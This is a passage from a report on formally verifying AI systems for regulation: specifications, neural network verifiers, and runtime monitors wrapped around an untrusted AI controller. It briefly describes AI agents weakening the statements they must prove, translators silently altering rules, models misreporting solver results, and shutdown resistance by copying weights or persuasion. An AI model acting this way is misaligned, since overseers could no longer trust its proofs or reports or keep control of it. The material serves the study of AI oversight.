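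The programme's stated reasons for dropping gatekeepers for powerful AI are the speed of AI progress and the state of international politics. It did not try such gatekeepers and find that they failed. Still, supporters of compulsory proof no longer have a publicly funded effort to win agreement for it. The demonstrations due before the programme ends in late 2027 will mostly concern conventional software and control systems. Ammann hopes they will change what standards bodies believe is achievable.

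## Choosing a property that can be proved

FLI's RT3 tier requires controllability, and Article 15 of the AI Act requires robustness. Proving either one requires first rewriting it as a formula in which every term refers to something in the formal model, such as an input, an output, a memory address or a time. *SoK*, a 2026 review of formal methods for fact-checking by Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, notes that the AI Act's obligations "function as specifications without being written in a specification language".

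Rewriting a legal sentence usually changes its meaning a little, because lawyers expect readers to fill gaps. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) studied this with clauses from real non-disclosure agreements. An existing dataset recorded whether each clause supported a given statement, contradicted it or left it open. When the team relabelled examples by strict logic, 71 supported statements and 18 contradicted ones moved to "left open". For instance, one clause allows a recipient to use information "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed". Most readers would conclude that the recipient may not use it for purposes outside the agreement. Strictly, that follows only if the agreement defines the purpose, which the clause doesn't establish.

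If a clause leaves out an assumption that a proof needs, somebody has to add it. The two annotators disagreed on 19 percent of the labels, mostly about whether a clause was sufficient without an added assumption. Drafters should therefore not expect a legal sentence to have a single correct formula.

### What each formula would have to mention

| Property | What the formula mentions | Can a drafter define the terms? |
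|---|---|---|
| Output limit: the day's total never passes 50 units | An output and a number | Yes |
| Monotonicity: more wear never raises a part's predicted remaining life | Two inputs, their order and the two outputs | Yes |
| Local robustness: a small change to a picture never changes its label | A given input, a distance and a maximum change | Yes, but the choices are open to dispute |
| Invariance: changing the sex field never changes the decision | The field and the decision | Yes, if the attribute has its own field |
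| Access rule: the program never opens a file outside one folder | File paths and requests to the operating system | Yes |
| Memory safety: the program never reads or writes outside its own memory | Memory addresses and the rules of the programming language | Yes |
| "Controllable" | A stop signal, the outputs, a time limit and the operator's understanding | In part |
| "Never resists shutdown" | Every act that counts as resistance, including persuasion | Only for a fixed list of acts |
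| "Does no harm" | Everyone affected, how the output reaches them and what would have happened otherwise | Only for a narrow use |

Engineers already use the first few of these properties. *Robustness Verification* (Ducoffe, 2024) lists requirements for surrogate models, which are networks that stand in for a slower calculation. The output must be monotonic in some inputs and stay between a lower and an upper limit when the input changes by up to 5 percent. *IPC Project ForMuLA*, by the EU's aviation regulator EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, looked at monotonicity in a network that estimates how much useful life a part has left.

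Monotonicity should appeal to regulators because an expert can state it without choosing a number. But the expert must be right about the direction over the whole input domain. Health risks are higher at both very low and very high body weights, for example, so a risk score that always rose with weight would be wrong for underweight patients.

The access and memory rules are precise because the designers of operating systems and programming languages have already defined the terms. Even so, engineers verifying conventional software still have many choices to make. In *The proof is in the spec*, a post for the company Runtime Verification, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe a queue that several programs use at once. Before proving anything, an engineer must choose whether to prove memory safety, first-in-first-out order or some other property, and whether to assume that the computer can run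 out of memory.

A formula can express only part of what "controllable" means. Buscemi and colleagues include a check called "manual override", in which an assessor confirms that a human operator can take control at any time. For a robot, the formula could be that if the operator presses stop at time t, the motors receive no command after t + 0.2 seconds, whatever the system was doing. All of those terms can be defined. But the Act's duty of human oversight also requires the operator to understand the system well enough to know when to press stop, and that understanding depends on training and on the design of the screen.

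A drafter can specify "never resists shutdown" by listing forbidden acts, such as blocking the stop signal, copying the weights to another machine or scheduling a restart. An operating system can detect each of these. Persuasion is much harder to specify, because the formula would have to forbid messages that manipulate the operator into leaving the system on, yet permit an honest warning that a patient is still connected to it. Nobody has a definition that separates the two from the text alone. A certificate should therefore name the acts that its proof covers and avoid the general phrase "never resists shutdown".

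"Does no harm" can be defined only by replacing harm with something measurable, such as the limit of 60 milligrams per litre for the AI-controlled pump. Even that limit does not capture every harm, because a pump that never delivers any drug also meets it.

### Robustness under Article 15

A common way to formalise the robustness duty is local robustness:

*For all x′ with distance(x, x′) ≤ ε, the decision on x′ equals the decision on x.*

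Here x is a given input, x′ is an altered version of it, and ε is the largest alteration that the property covers. *Lost in Vagueness* points out that Article 15 sets general objectives without parameters, metrics or acceptability thresholds. The Act therefore leaves the drafter to choose the inputs, the distance and ε.

Requiring decisions to be stable around every input doesn't work, because any tool with a cut-off has people just below it, and a small change can move them across. *A Brief Account of Explainability, Interpretability, and Verifiability in AI* (Bollig, 2025) uses a toy hiring tool that reduces each CV to two numbers and invites the applicant if the higher one is at least 5. If ε allows each number to change by up to 0.5, an applicant with 3 and 4.2 can reach at most 4.7, so the decision is stable. An applicant with 3 and 4.8 can reach 5.3, so the property fails, although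 nothing is wrong with the tool.

If the property had to hold around every possible applicant, only a tool that gave everyone the same decision could pass. This is because a series of 0.5 steps connects the weakest applicant to the strongest, and the decision could not change at any step. A workable requirement must therefore specify its inputs, such as a set of cases that experts consider clear. The proof then covers those cases and their neighbours, but it may not cover a new applicant.

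The alterations a proof covers depend on how distance is measured. A colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 30,000 colour values between 0 and 1. One alteration shifts every value by 0.01, which hardly anyone would notice. Another turns a single black pixel white. Both altered pictures are 1.73 away from the original in ordinary straight-line distance. If distance means the largest change in any one value, the faint shift is 0.01 away and the white pixel is 1 away. A proof that uses this second measure with ε = 0.02 covers the faint shift but not the white pixel.

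Some changes that matter don't fit either measure. *Lost in Vagueness* compares two studies of networks that detect disease in images. In one, researchers tested the robustness of a network that detects kidney cancer in tissue slides against six kinds of deliberate attack. In the other, researchers trained a network to detect tuberculosis in chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, then tested it on American X-rays. Local robustness suits the first study fairly well. In the second, an American patient's X-ray is not a slightly altered copy of a Chinese patient's, so a proof about small alterations would not cover the difference between them.

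Text and news photographs raise a similar difficulty. For text, a proof can cover every replacement of words from a declared list of synonyms, so the permitted changes don't have to be defined by a distance. But propagandists often attach an unaltered photograph to the wrong event, and the distance between the original and the misused picture is then zero. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that a certificate can be sound and still cover the wrong set of changes.

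If developers choose ε themselves, they can make it too small to mean anything. In an ordinary image file, each colour value moves in steps of 1/255, or about 0.004. If ε limits the change to each value, a proof with ε = 0.003 is valid but covers no other image the file could hold. An ε of 0.5 is too large for any useful classifier to satisfy, because every image is then within ε of plain grey, and the network would have to give a cat and a dog the same label it gives grey.

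Between those extremes, the right value depends on facts such as how noisy the camera is, and on how serious an error would be, which is a policy judgement. *Lost in Vagueness* argues for less tolerance where the risks are higher, as in clinical decisions.

Even with good choices, the formula only requires decisions to be stable, so a network that confidently mislabels a tumour can satisfy it. It also treats every change of decision as equally bad. In a video filter for children, a switch from "harmful" to "safe" is much worse than the reverse. A drafter can instead write a one-sided property, which requires the filter to block every slightly altered version of a video it blocks. This is closer to what parents need, and a developer could satisfy it without also making the filter's "safe" decisions stable.

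### Non-discrimination in a hiring tool

Bollig describes a fair classifier as one whose decisions are independent of sensitive features. For sex, the simplest formula is:

*For every applicant, changing only the sex field never changes the decision.*

This property can be stated without ε or a distance measure, and it can hold over the whole input domain. A developer can make it true by deleting the field.

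Now suppose that 50 women and 50 men apply for a job, and the tool rejects everyone with a career gap and accepts everyone else. Twenty of the women and five of the men have a gap, so the tool rejects 40 percent of the women and 10 percent of the men. Yet changing the sex field on any application would not change the decision, because the decision depends only on the career gap. A proof checker would therefore confirm that the property holds without exception.

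EU equality law also prohibits neutral criteria that put one sex at a particular disadvantage, unless the employer can justify them. The proof is therefore no defence against the complaint these women would most likely bring.

A drafter could add a second property, that the rejection rates for women and men differ by no more than 5 percentage points. The tool fails this, with a difference of 30 points. But the new property concerns a group of people, not a single input. A developer can compute it for these hundred applicants, but a claim about future applicants needs a model of who will apply, or statistical evidence. Someone also has to justify the 5-point limit. And the formula can't express the employer's defence, because whether a career gap matters depends on what the job involves.

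Another option is to require that changing the career-gap field never changes the decision either. This can be proved for every input, but it prevents the tool from using career gaps even where they are relevant. The developer would also have to consider every other field that correlates with sex, such as part-time work. If applicants send a CV as free text, there may be no field to change. Replacing "she" with "he" would still leave details that indicate the applicant's sex, such as maternity leave or a place in the women's football team.

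### How specifications fail

The hiring formula is too weak, because a system can satisfy it and still do what the rule was supposed to prevent. The dose limiter's property, g + d ≤ 50, is also too weak, where g is the amount the patient has already had and d is the new dose. A program that always sets d to 0 satisfies it whenever g starts between 0 and 50. To exclude that program, the specification must also require d = r whenever g + r ≤ 50, where r is the dose the nurse requests.

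Engineers find such gaps by breaking a program on purpose and checking whether the verifier still accepts it. Amaral, Mendes and Campos (2025), in *MutDafny*, did this for Dafny, a programming language in which the specification sits beside the code. One of their examples is a program that should return every item two lists have in common. Its specification required each returned item to be in both lists, but didn't require the program to return all such items. With a few lines deleted, the program always returned an empty list, and the verifier still accepted it.

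Their tool plants 40 kinds of fault. The team ran it on 794 programs, then examined 284 of the uncaught faults by hand and found five weak specifications in real projects, about one for every 241 lines of code. A person has to examine the uncaught faults because some planted faults don't change what the program does. *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026), a test set for specifications that AI models write, reduces that work by keeping only broken programs that fail the original tests.

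*Spec-Harness* (2026) scores a specification on the share of correct results it accepts and the share of altered results it rejects. An empty specification scores 1.0 on the first and 0.0 on the second, so an assessor who saw only the first score would learn almost nothing. The dose limiter's original property gets the same two scores when g = 10 and r = 20, because it accepts the correct dose of 20 but also accepts 0, 19 and 21. With the extra rule, the specification rejects all three incorrect doses.

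A *vacuous* property is true only because its conditions never occur. Tolmach and Klaus describe an AI translator that was given the deliberately false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct value is 45). The translator made x a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the false claim became provable. The remedy is to require the developer to supply at least one realistic case in which the conditions hold.

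If two *requirements* contradict each other, no system can pass. For example, when g = 45 and r = 20, a pump can't both deliver every request in full and keep the total to 50 units. Developers will find this kind of error themselves, because their proofs will keep failing. Contradictory *assumptions* let every system pass, because any statement follows from a contradiction. Developers have no reason to complain about that, but the vacuity check also catches it, since no case can satisfy contradictory assumptions.

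A specification also needs review by people who know the field. Their review is more useful if they write test cases before they see the formula. A nurse might note that a dose of 0 is unacceptable when the patient has had 10 units and needs 20. An employment lawyer might describe a hiring tool that rejects everyone with a career gap. If the specification accepts either, the assessor knows it is too weak before anyone spends money on a proof.

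This still depends on someone thinking of the case. Amaral and colleagues cite an earlier study that found 16 faults in three formally verified distributed systems, some caused by wrong or incomplete specifications.

### Machine translation of rules

Few lawyers can write formal logic, and an AI model that translates a rule for them may get its meaning wrong. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safety rules for AI agents, and they call specification the bottleneck. When the AI model GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language on one benchmark, 96.1 percent of its translations were well-formed, but only 24.8 percent had the right meaning. The best model with special training got the meaning right in 34.2 percent of cases.

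These figures are a poor guide to what current models can do, because GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the survey rates the certainty of most of its main claims as very low. In newer work, though, translations can still be well-formed without being faithful to the original. Tolmach and Klaus cite a 2026 study in which an agent translated graduate-level mathematics into formal statements. The proof software accepted 89.5 percent of the statements as well-formed, and 60.5 percent were faithful.

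Some translation systems also correct mistakes without flagging them. *FaithformBench* (2026), by Cornish and colleagues, planted errors in steps of mathematical reasoning and tested whether eight translation systems preserved them. All four specially trained systems often turned the false statement into a true one. General-purpose models did this significantly less often.

Silently correcting an error while translating a rule into a formula would be a serious fault in legislation, though it might be welcome in mathematics homework. If a draft rule set a limit of 500 units where its drafters meant 50, a translator that wrote 50 without flagging the change would produce a formula for a rule that nobody had adopted, and the drafters would never learn of their mistake.

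AI models are still useful for first drafts, which people can then test on broken systems and compare with the original wording. The authority should also run the logic solver itself. When Wang and colleagues told five AI models to reach their answers by running a solver, all five sometimes reported conclusions that the real solver's output didn't support.

### Who should write the specification

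The developer knows the system best but also has the strongest reason to choose a weak property. Tolmach and Klaus warn that an AI agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement it must prove. A company that needs a certificate to sell its product has the same incentive. It could, without lying, choose an ε of 0.003 or prove invariance to a field it had already deleted.

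A legislature or regulator has the authority to decide how much unequal treatment is too much, or how much weight to give a missed tumour. But it can't write a formula for every product, and a value of ε fixed in statute would be based on today's cameras and could become outdated as they change.

That leaves much of the work to standards bodies. *Lost in Vagueness* proposes a general standard for shared terms and principles, with separate standards for each domain that list the disturbances a system must withstand. Separate standards suit formal verification well, because a formula for a system that reads X-rays has little in common with one for a system that screens CVs. The paper also proposes a public repository where providers could suggest new methods between revisions, and it notes that copyright restricts access to standards. Restricted access is a bigger problem for a specification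 than for most technical documents, since a rejected applicant would need to read the formula to see that it does not cover career gaps.

A sensible division of responsibility would leave value judgments to the law, including which kinds of harm and unequal treatment a specification must rule out. The standard for each domain would set the form of the property, the distance metric and a minimum ε, and the developer would supply the inputs and assumptions for its own product. The assessor should choose the broken systems that the specification has to reject, and should keep them confidential until the developer has submitted the specification. Otherwise the developer could write a specification that excludes those systems and very little else.

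## Proving a property of a neural network

Once there is a specification, the developer runs a verifier on the network. The assessor then receives a file holding the network, a file holding the property and a one-word result. To judge that result, the assessor needs to know roughly how verifiers work, how large a network they can handle and how often they are wrong.

### A network with two hidden units

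A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies an activation function to the total. Verification research has concentrated on the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive total unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. In a ReLU network, all the hidden units (those between input and output) use this function. A unit is active when its total is positive and inactive when it is negative.

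A verifier checks whether the output has the stated property for every input in the input domain by searching for a counterexample. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) explains the resulting labels. "Unsat" means that no counterexample exists, so the property holds. "Sat", which an assessor could misread as "satisfactory", means that the verifier found a counterexample, so the property does not hold.

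Consider a network with one input, x, which lies between −1 and 1:

- the first hidden unit computes a = ReLU(x);
- the second computes b = ReLU(−x);
- the output is y = a + b.

The property to prove is that y is at most 1.5. A person can see that the network computes the absolute value of x, so y never exceeds 1, but a verifier has to work this out from the weights.

The method that needs the least computation is interval bound propagation, which carries a range for each number through the network. Since x lies between −1 and 1, a and b each lie between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. That range goes above 1.5, so the result is inconclusive. As with the dose limiter, the ranges don't capture that a and b are never large together.

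Splitting the input domain at x = 0 fixes this. When x is between 0 and 1, b is 0 and a equals x, so y is at most 1. When x is between −1 and 0, a is 0 and b equals −x, so y is at most 1. The two halves cover every input, so this proves the property.

A more precise form of bound propagation, called CROWN, replaces the ranges with straight lines. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never rises above the line (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) never rises above (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds the two lines, x cancels out and leaves y ≤ 1. This proves the property without splitting, because the lines express the bounds on both a and b in terms of x.

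The lines are still too loose in places. At x = 0 they allow a and b to be 0.5 each, when both are actually 0. Errors like this build up from layer to layer, very quickly with plain intervals. Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured this effect by using intervals for part of the calculation in networks with 256 units per layer. The output bounds hardly moved with two layers, but they moved by about 2.5 to 5.6 with four layers and by more than 700 with six. The bounds were sound in every case, but bounds that wide can rarely prove a property.

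Most leading verifiers therefore combine bounds with splitting, a method called branch and bound. The verifier first computes bounds for the whole input domain. If they are too wide to prove the property, it splits the problem, either by dividing the range of an input or by treating one unit's active and inactive states as separate cases. It then computes new bounds for each part, and continues until it has proved the property for every part, found a counterexample or run out of time.

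An assessor may also encounter general-purpose solvers, such as satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, which search for numbers that meet every condition in a list. Here the conditions would be the range of x, the equations for a, b and y, and y > 1.5. If a is active and b is not, then y = x, so x would have to exceed 1.5, which is outside its range. The opposite case fails in the same way, so no counterexample exists.

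A mixed-integer solver gives each unit a switch, p, that must be 0 or 1. For the first unit, it uses the conditions a ≥ 0, a ≥ x, a ≤ p and a ≤ x + 1 − p, which force a to equal x when p = 1 and 0 when p = 0. The solver then finds the largest possible y, which is 1.

### The number of cases

A unit is undecided if its total could be positive for some inputs in the domain and negative for others. Each undecided unit has two possible states, so n of them have up to 2^n combinations. With 20 units that is about a million, and with 300 it is about 10^90, far more than any computer could check.

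Verifiers rarely have to check every combination. The network above has two undecided units and so four combinations, but a single split at x = 0 settles both units. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) found in *Reluplex* that splitting on about 10 percent of the units in their 300-unit networks often settled all the rest.

They also proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it, but finding one is as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check. They proved this by translating logic puzzles into networks, so that a puzzle has a solution exactly when its network has a counterexample. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore solve all those puzzles quickly, which no known method can do.

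This result concerns the worst case. A particular trained network may still be easy to verify, and there is no set size beyond which proof becomes impossible. Fast incomplete verifiers are also still possible, since they may answer "inconclusive" on difficult cases. NP-completeness therefore doesn't excuse a developer from attempting verification, though a regulator can't assume that spending ten times as much on computing will produce an answer.

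An assessor can check a counterexample in a moment because it is a single input, but a proof may have to cover every case the verifier split the problem into. For one property, Katz and colleagues needed 1.5 million splits across 41 networks.

### ACAS Xu

Those networks came from ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft whether to turn when another aircraft is near. Its developers had a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which they feared was too large for certified aircraft hardware. As a possible replacement, they trained 45 small networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each takes five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both, and scores five possible instructions from "clear of conflict" to "strong right".

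Developers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network could still give a bad instruction somewhere between the tested points. Earlier verifiers built for neural networks had managed only 10 to 20 hidden units. Katz and colleagues' tool, Reluplex, uses a method for solving linear equations and inequalities that lets units break the ReLU rule temporarily, then repairs them. It splits a unit into cases only after repeated repairs. They tried ten properties, with these results among others:

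- **Other aircraft directly ahead:** the network never answers "clear of conflict". The tool proved two versions of this for 42 networks each, in about 11 hours altogether.
- **Other aircraft distant and much slower:** the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit (a low score is good). The tool proved this for 41 networks in about 110 hours and ran out of time on the other four.
- **Large vertical separation:** one network never orders a strong turn. The tool ran out of time.
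- **Large vertical separation after a "weak left" instruction:** one network answers either "clear of conflict" or "weak left" again. This was false, and the tool took about 11 hours to find the counterexample.

Another property required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the other aircraft was distant and slow. It failed on 35 of 36 networks. Katz and colleagues report that these failures were later judged acceptable because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous instruction. The property may well have been too strict, but the episode shows how a developer could explain away a counterexample. An authority should want to approve such an explanation itself before the developer removes a failed property from the specification.

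By 2026 this had become an easy problem. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property, with a limit of 116 seconds each. The tools proved that the property held in 139 combinations and found counterexamples in the other 47.

### What verifiers can handle in 2026

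VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams entered and the main track had 16 sets of tasks. The 2026 results cover 13 tools and 24 sets. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the time limits in a set normally total no more than six hours. The tools run on rented machines, most of which have a single graphics processor.

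α,β-CROWN won in both years, using branch and bound with the straight-line bounds described above. In 2026 it solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, or 94 percent. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182.

| Networks | Tasks | Average time limit | Solved by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, 13,000 parameters | 186 | 2 minutes | 100% |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts, 60,000 to 262,000 parameters | 62 | 6 minutes | 100% |
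| Generators of road images, 500,000 to 68 million parameters | 21 | 17 minutes | 95% |
| Small image classifiers, 575,000 to 1.1 million parameters | 180 | 30 seconds | 84% |
| Larger image classifiers, 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters | 200 | 100 seconds | 80% |
| Image classifiers that researchers trained for verification | 60 | 6 minutes | 63% |

The overall figure of 94 percent is a poor guide to how well verification would work on a new product. Nearly a third of the tasks concern text classifiers with only 4,000 parameters. But several sets exclude tasks that a simple verifier could solve, which makes verification look harder than it is. A developer seeking approval could also spend weeks on a proof instead of minutes.

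The second row of the table is encouraging for regulators. Seven tools solved all 62 tasks, which involve the same kind of network that EASA and Collins Aerospace studied and properties that include monotonicity. Monotonicity compares the network's outputs for two inputs, as does the rule that changing the sex field never changes a hiring decision. Until 2026 the competition's standard file format couldn't express properties that involve running the same network twice. The new version can, so an authority could ask for such properties in a form that several tools can read.

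How hard a network is to verify depends on its number of inputs as well as its size. The road-image generators in the table have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, so a verifier can divide up the input domain. That is much harder for a photograph with thousands of colour values. The largest network in the competition, an image classifier called VGG-16, has 138 million parameters and 150,528 input values. Its verification tasks range from changes to a single pixel to small changes to every pixel at once.

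Memory is another limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin describe a layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 units, whose weights alone fill about 4 gigabytes before the verifier has stored any bounds. By sharing the weights between two graphics processors, they cut peak memory by 34 to 39 percent in wide networks without changing the bounds. These savings help, but they are too small to make it feasible to verify a model with billions of parameters.

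### When verifiers disagree

Nobody knows the right answer to most competition tasks in advance. If one tool reports a proof and another a counterexample, the organisers test the second tool's claim by running the network on its counterexample and checking whether the property fails. A tool loses 150 points for a wrong answer and gains 10 for a right one.

In 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. The winner had one, NeuralSAT (fourth place) had 94, and a new tool called Agate had 955. These counts include missing and invalid counterexamples, which a late bug caused Agate to produce. Such errors are harmless in certification because an assessor who runs the network will notice them at once. A false proof is much more dangerous. The organisers can detect one only if some tool finds a valid counterexample or they already know the answer,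 so they may have missed some. For this reason, two of the sets contain puzzles with known answers or counterexamples that ordinary searches are likely to miss.

One entrant, SobolBox, is not even designed to be sound. It samples the network's outputs, looks for the extremes and returns "unsat" if none of them violates the property. Its developer calls these results "high-confidence but unsound". A sound verifier also returns "unsat" when it has proved the property, so an authority has to ask which tool produced the result and with what settings.

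Researchers at Stony Brook University built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months using Claude Code, an AI coding tool. It solved 3,108 tasks, and the organisers recorded no incorrect answers. An assessor would have trouble establishing why a program built this way deserves trust, but wouldn't need to if a proof checker could confirm its results. The competition doesn't yet require tools to produce proofs that a checker could confirm, although Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal. Until it does, "proved" usually means only that a large program reported a proof, and running a second, independent verifier is the obvious precaution.

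### Transformers and language models

Transformers are harder to verify than plain ReLU networks because their attention layers multiply together values known only to lie within a range. Suppose two such values, q and k, each lie between −1 and 1. Their product is at most q − k + 1, but at q = 1 and k = −1 this bound is 3 while the product is −1. The bound k − q + 1 is exact at that point, but it is 3 at q = −1 and k = 1, where the product is also −1. Using whichever bound is lower at each point would be more accurate, but following both choices through every multiplication soon creates too many cases.

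*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) shows how to write the lower of the two bounds with a ReLU, so that the usual methods apply. The researchers tested their method on small classifiers that label a text as positive or negative. The property to prove was that the label stays the same when the embeddings of chosen words (the lists of numbers that represent them inside the network) move by up to ε. The method gave tighter bounds than the previous best on most of 1,400 tasks. The researchers still describe transformer verification as "at a very early stage".

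Results for language models that generate text are narrower, and the most recent ones concern GPT-2, a model from 2019 with 124 million parameters in its smallest version:

- **The next word.** *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) considers whether GPT-2's top choice for the next token (a word or part of one) stays the same when the embeddings move slightly. At a radius of 0.002, the method certified 40 percent of 50 samples. However, it multiplies its error estimate by a safety factor. A factor of 1.5 certified 54 percent but let through some false results, so the factor became 2. Random sampling and deliberate attacks then found no more errors, which is good evidence but falls short of a proof.
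- **One layer at a time.** Researchers often study a language model through a simpler network that imitates one of its layers. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved limits on how far such imitations can differ from GPT-2's own layers, over sets of inputs that they built from synonym replacements. They didn't prove anything about the model's answers, and they say that verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model".
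- **Closing a quotation mark.** *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) used a solver to check a circuit of three connections that closes quotation marks. The check covers a list of 1,280 prompts and a GPT-2 with some parts removed and others replaced by ordinary programs. A computer could also simply run all 1,280 prompts, so the value of the work lies in the method.

None of these comes close to proving that a chatbot will refuse dangerous requests. Better tools would not be enough, because many of the properties people would like to prove are probably false, and a sound verifier cannot prove a false property. For example, Ladner and Althoff found that replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next-token prediction in 21 percent of cases.

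The size of the input domain is another obstacle. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which gives about 10^47 texts of ten tokens. A verifier that can only run the model would, in the worst case, have to try them all. Proof becomes practical only if the domain has some structure to reason about, such as a fixed grammar.

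A developer can sometimes verify a small component instead. One of the 4,000-parameter text classifiers in VNN-COMP recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. A chatbot could use it to meet a legal duty to disclose that it is an AI system. A separate language model first turns the question into 30 numbers. The verifier then proves that the classifier recognises every point in a box drawn around the known paraphrases of that question. But a new paraphrase may fall outside the box, and the proof doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers or the one that writes the reply.

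### Training a network so that it is easier to verify

Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify. In certified training, the training program computes bounds on the network's outputs and penalises the network when those bounds allow a wrong answer. The network then tends to have tighter bounds, so the verifier needs fewer splits.

The price is accuracy. Ladner and colleagues give figures for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes on which ordinary networks exceed 95 percent. "Certified accuracy" is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which a verifier has proved local robustness:

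| Network and largest change per colour value | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Verifier ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wide, 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| Standard width, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| Wide, 8/255 | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

At 8/255, the network misclassifies more than four in ten unaltered photographs. For a system that faces few deliberate attacks, the added robustness would be very poor compensation for that many errors. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy as well as robustness, so a standard that set only a minimum certified accuracy could push developers towards worse products. The first two rows show the same problem on a smaller scale. The wide network is more accurate on ordinary images but has lower certified accuracy, partly because the verifier more often failed to reach a result for it.

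### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network's insides. It builds a new classifier that adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the original network on each copy and takes the most common answer. Because the noise blurs the boundaries between classes, a small change in the input can shift the votes only slightly. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the winning class has a probability of at least p, where p is above one half, then the winner stays the same for every input within a straight-line distance of

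*σ × Φ⁻¹(p)*

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

Suppose σ is 0.25 and the network labels all 1,000 noisy copies of a photograph "car". With 99.9 percent confidence, p is then at least 0.993, and the radius is about 0.62. For a colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels, that radius covers a change of 0.6 in one colour value. It doesn't cover a shift of one step (1/255) in all 30,000 values, because the shifted picture is 0.68 away.

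The formula is a theorem, but p is estimated from samples, so the certificate holds only with the stated confidence. It also applies only to the smoothed classifier, not to the original network. A developer who relies on the certificate therefore has to deploy the smoothed version, which runs the network many times for each decision and is usually somewhat less accurate because of the noise. The method works on networks far too large for a verifier because it only needs to run them. Some VNN-COMP entrants also accept weaker guarantees to handle larger networks. One of them, NNV, has an option that calibrates its bounds on samples, which its developers say gives only probabilistic guarantees.

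### What an assessor can say about one network

Suppose a sound verifier returns "unsat" for one of the ACAS Xu networks and the property about an aircraft directly ahead. The assessor can then write that, for this network file, no combination of distance, angles and speeds within the listed ranges makes "clear of conflict" the chosen instruction. This covers every point in those ranges, which 1.5 million simulations could not do. The proof treats the network as a mathematical function, so the result holds on the aircraft's computer only if rounding there doesn't change the answer. It doesn't extend to the other 44 networks, or to the same network after further training.

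Local robustness is proved separately for each input, so an assessor can only list the inputs for which it holds. For the first CIFAR-10 network in the table above, the assessor could state that 6,604 named test images keep their correct label under any change of up to 2/255 in each colour value. This does not justify calling the network "66 percent robust", because customers will submit other images, and estimating how often the property holds for those requires statistics. The assessor also has to report the 658 images on which the verifier ran out of time as undecided. Counting them as failures would be unfair to the developer, and omitting them would overstate the certified share.

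## Proving the software around the AI model

Because verifiers can't handle large AI models, Ammann and Omohundro propose verifying the ordinary software around the model instead. Some of that software, such as a program that caps a dose, limits what the model can do. Other software runs the model or connects it to users, such as the operating system and the servers that pass users' questions to it. AI has recently made proofs about such software much easier to write.

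### An untrusted controller, a monitor and a fallback

The Simplex architecture is a standard way for control engineers to use a component they can't verify. The AI model proposes each action, and a runtime monitor checks the action before it takes effect. If the action fails the check, the monitor switches to a simple fallback controller, which performs less well but is small enough to verify.

| Component | What it receives | What the engineers prove |
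|---|---|---|
| AI controller | Sensor readings and any other data | Nothing |
| Runtime monitor | The proposed action and the sensor readings | It passes on an action only if the fallback could still keep the system safe afterwards |
| Fallback | Sensor readings | It keeps the system safe from any state in which the monitor may hand over control |

The monitor has to look ahead, because an action can be harmless in itself and still leave the fallback too little time. Consider a warehouse cart that an AI model drives at up to 2 metres per second. The fallback is to brake. The monitor measures the distance to the nearest obstacle ten times a second, and the engineers assume that:

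- the distance sensor is accurate to within 0.1 metres;
- the brakes take 0.1 seconds to engage, then slow the cart by 2 metres per second every second;
- the obstacle stays where it is.

At worst, the sensor overstates the distance by 0.1 metres, the cart travels 0.2 metres before the next check and another 0.2 before the brakes engage, and it then needs 1 metre to stop. So the monitor must brake whenever the measured distance is below 1.5 metres. With that rule, the cart never hits a stationary obstacle, whatever the AI model does.

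On a wet floor the brakes might slow the cart only half as quickly. It would then need 2 metres to stop, and in the worst case would hit the obstacle at about 1.4 metres per second. A person walking towards the cart would break the third assumption. The engineers can allow for both by making the cart brake earlier, but a cart that stops 4 metres from every shelf would be of little use.

The proof doesn't refer to the AI model, so the developer can retrain or replace the model without redoing the proof. The cart is an easy case, though, because it is nearly always safe when stationary, and many systems have no comparable safe state.

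### An insulin pump with a cap

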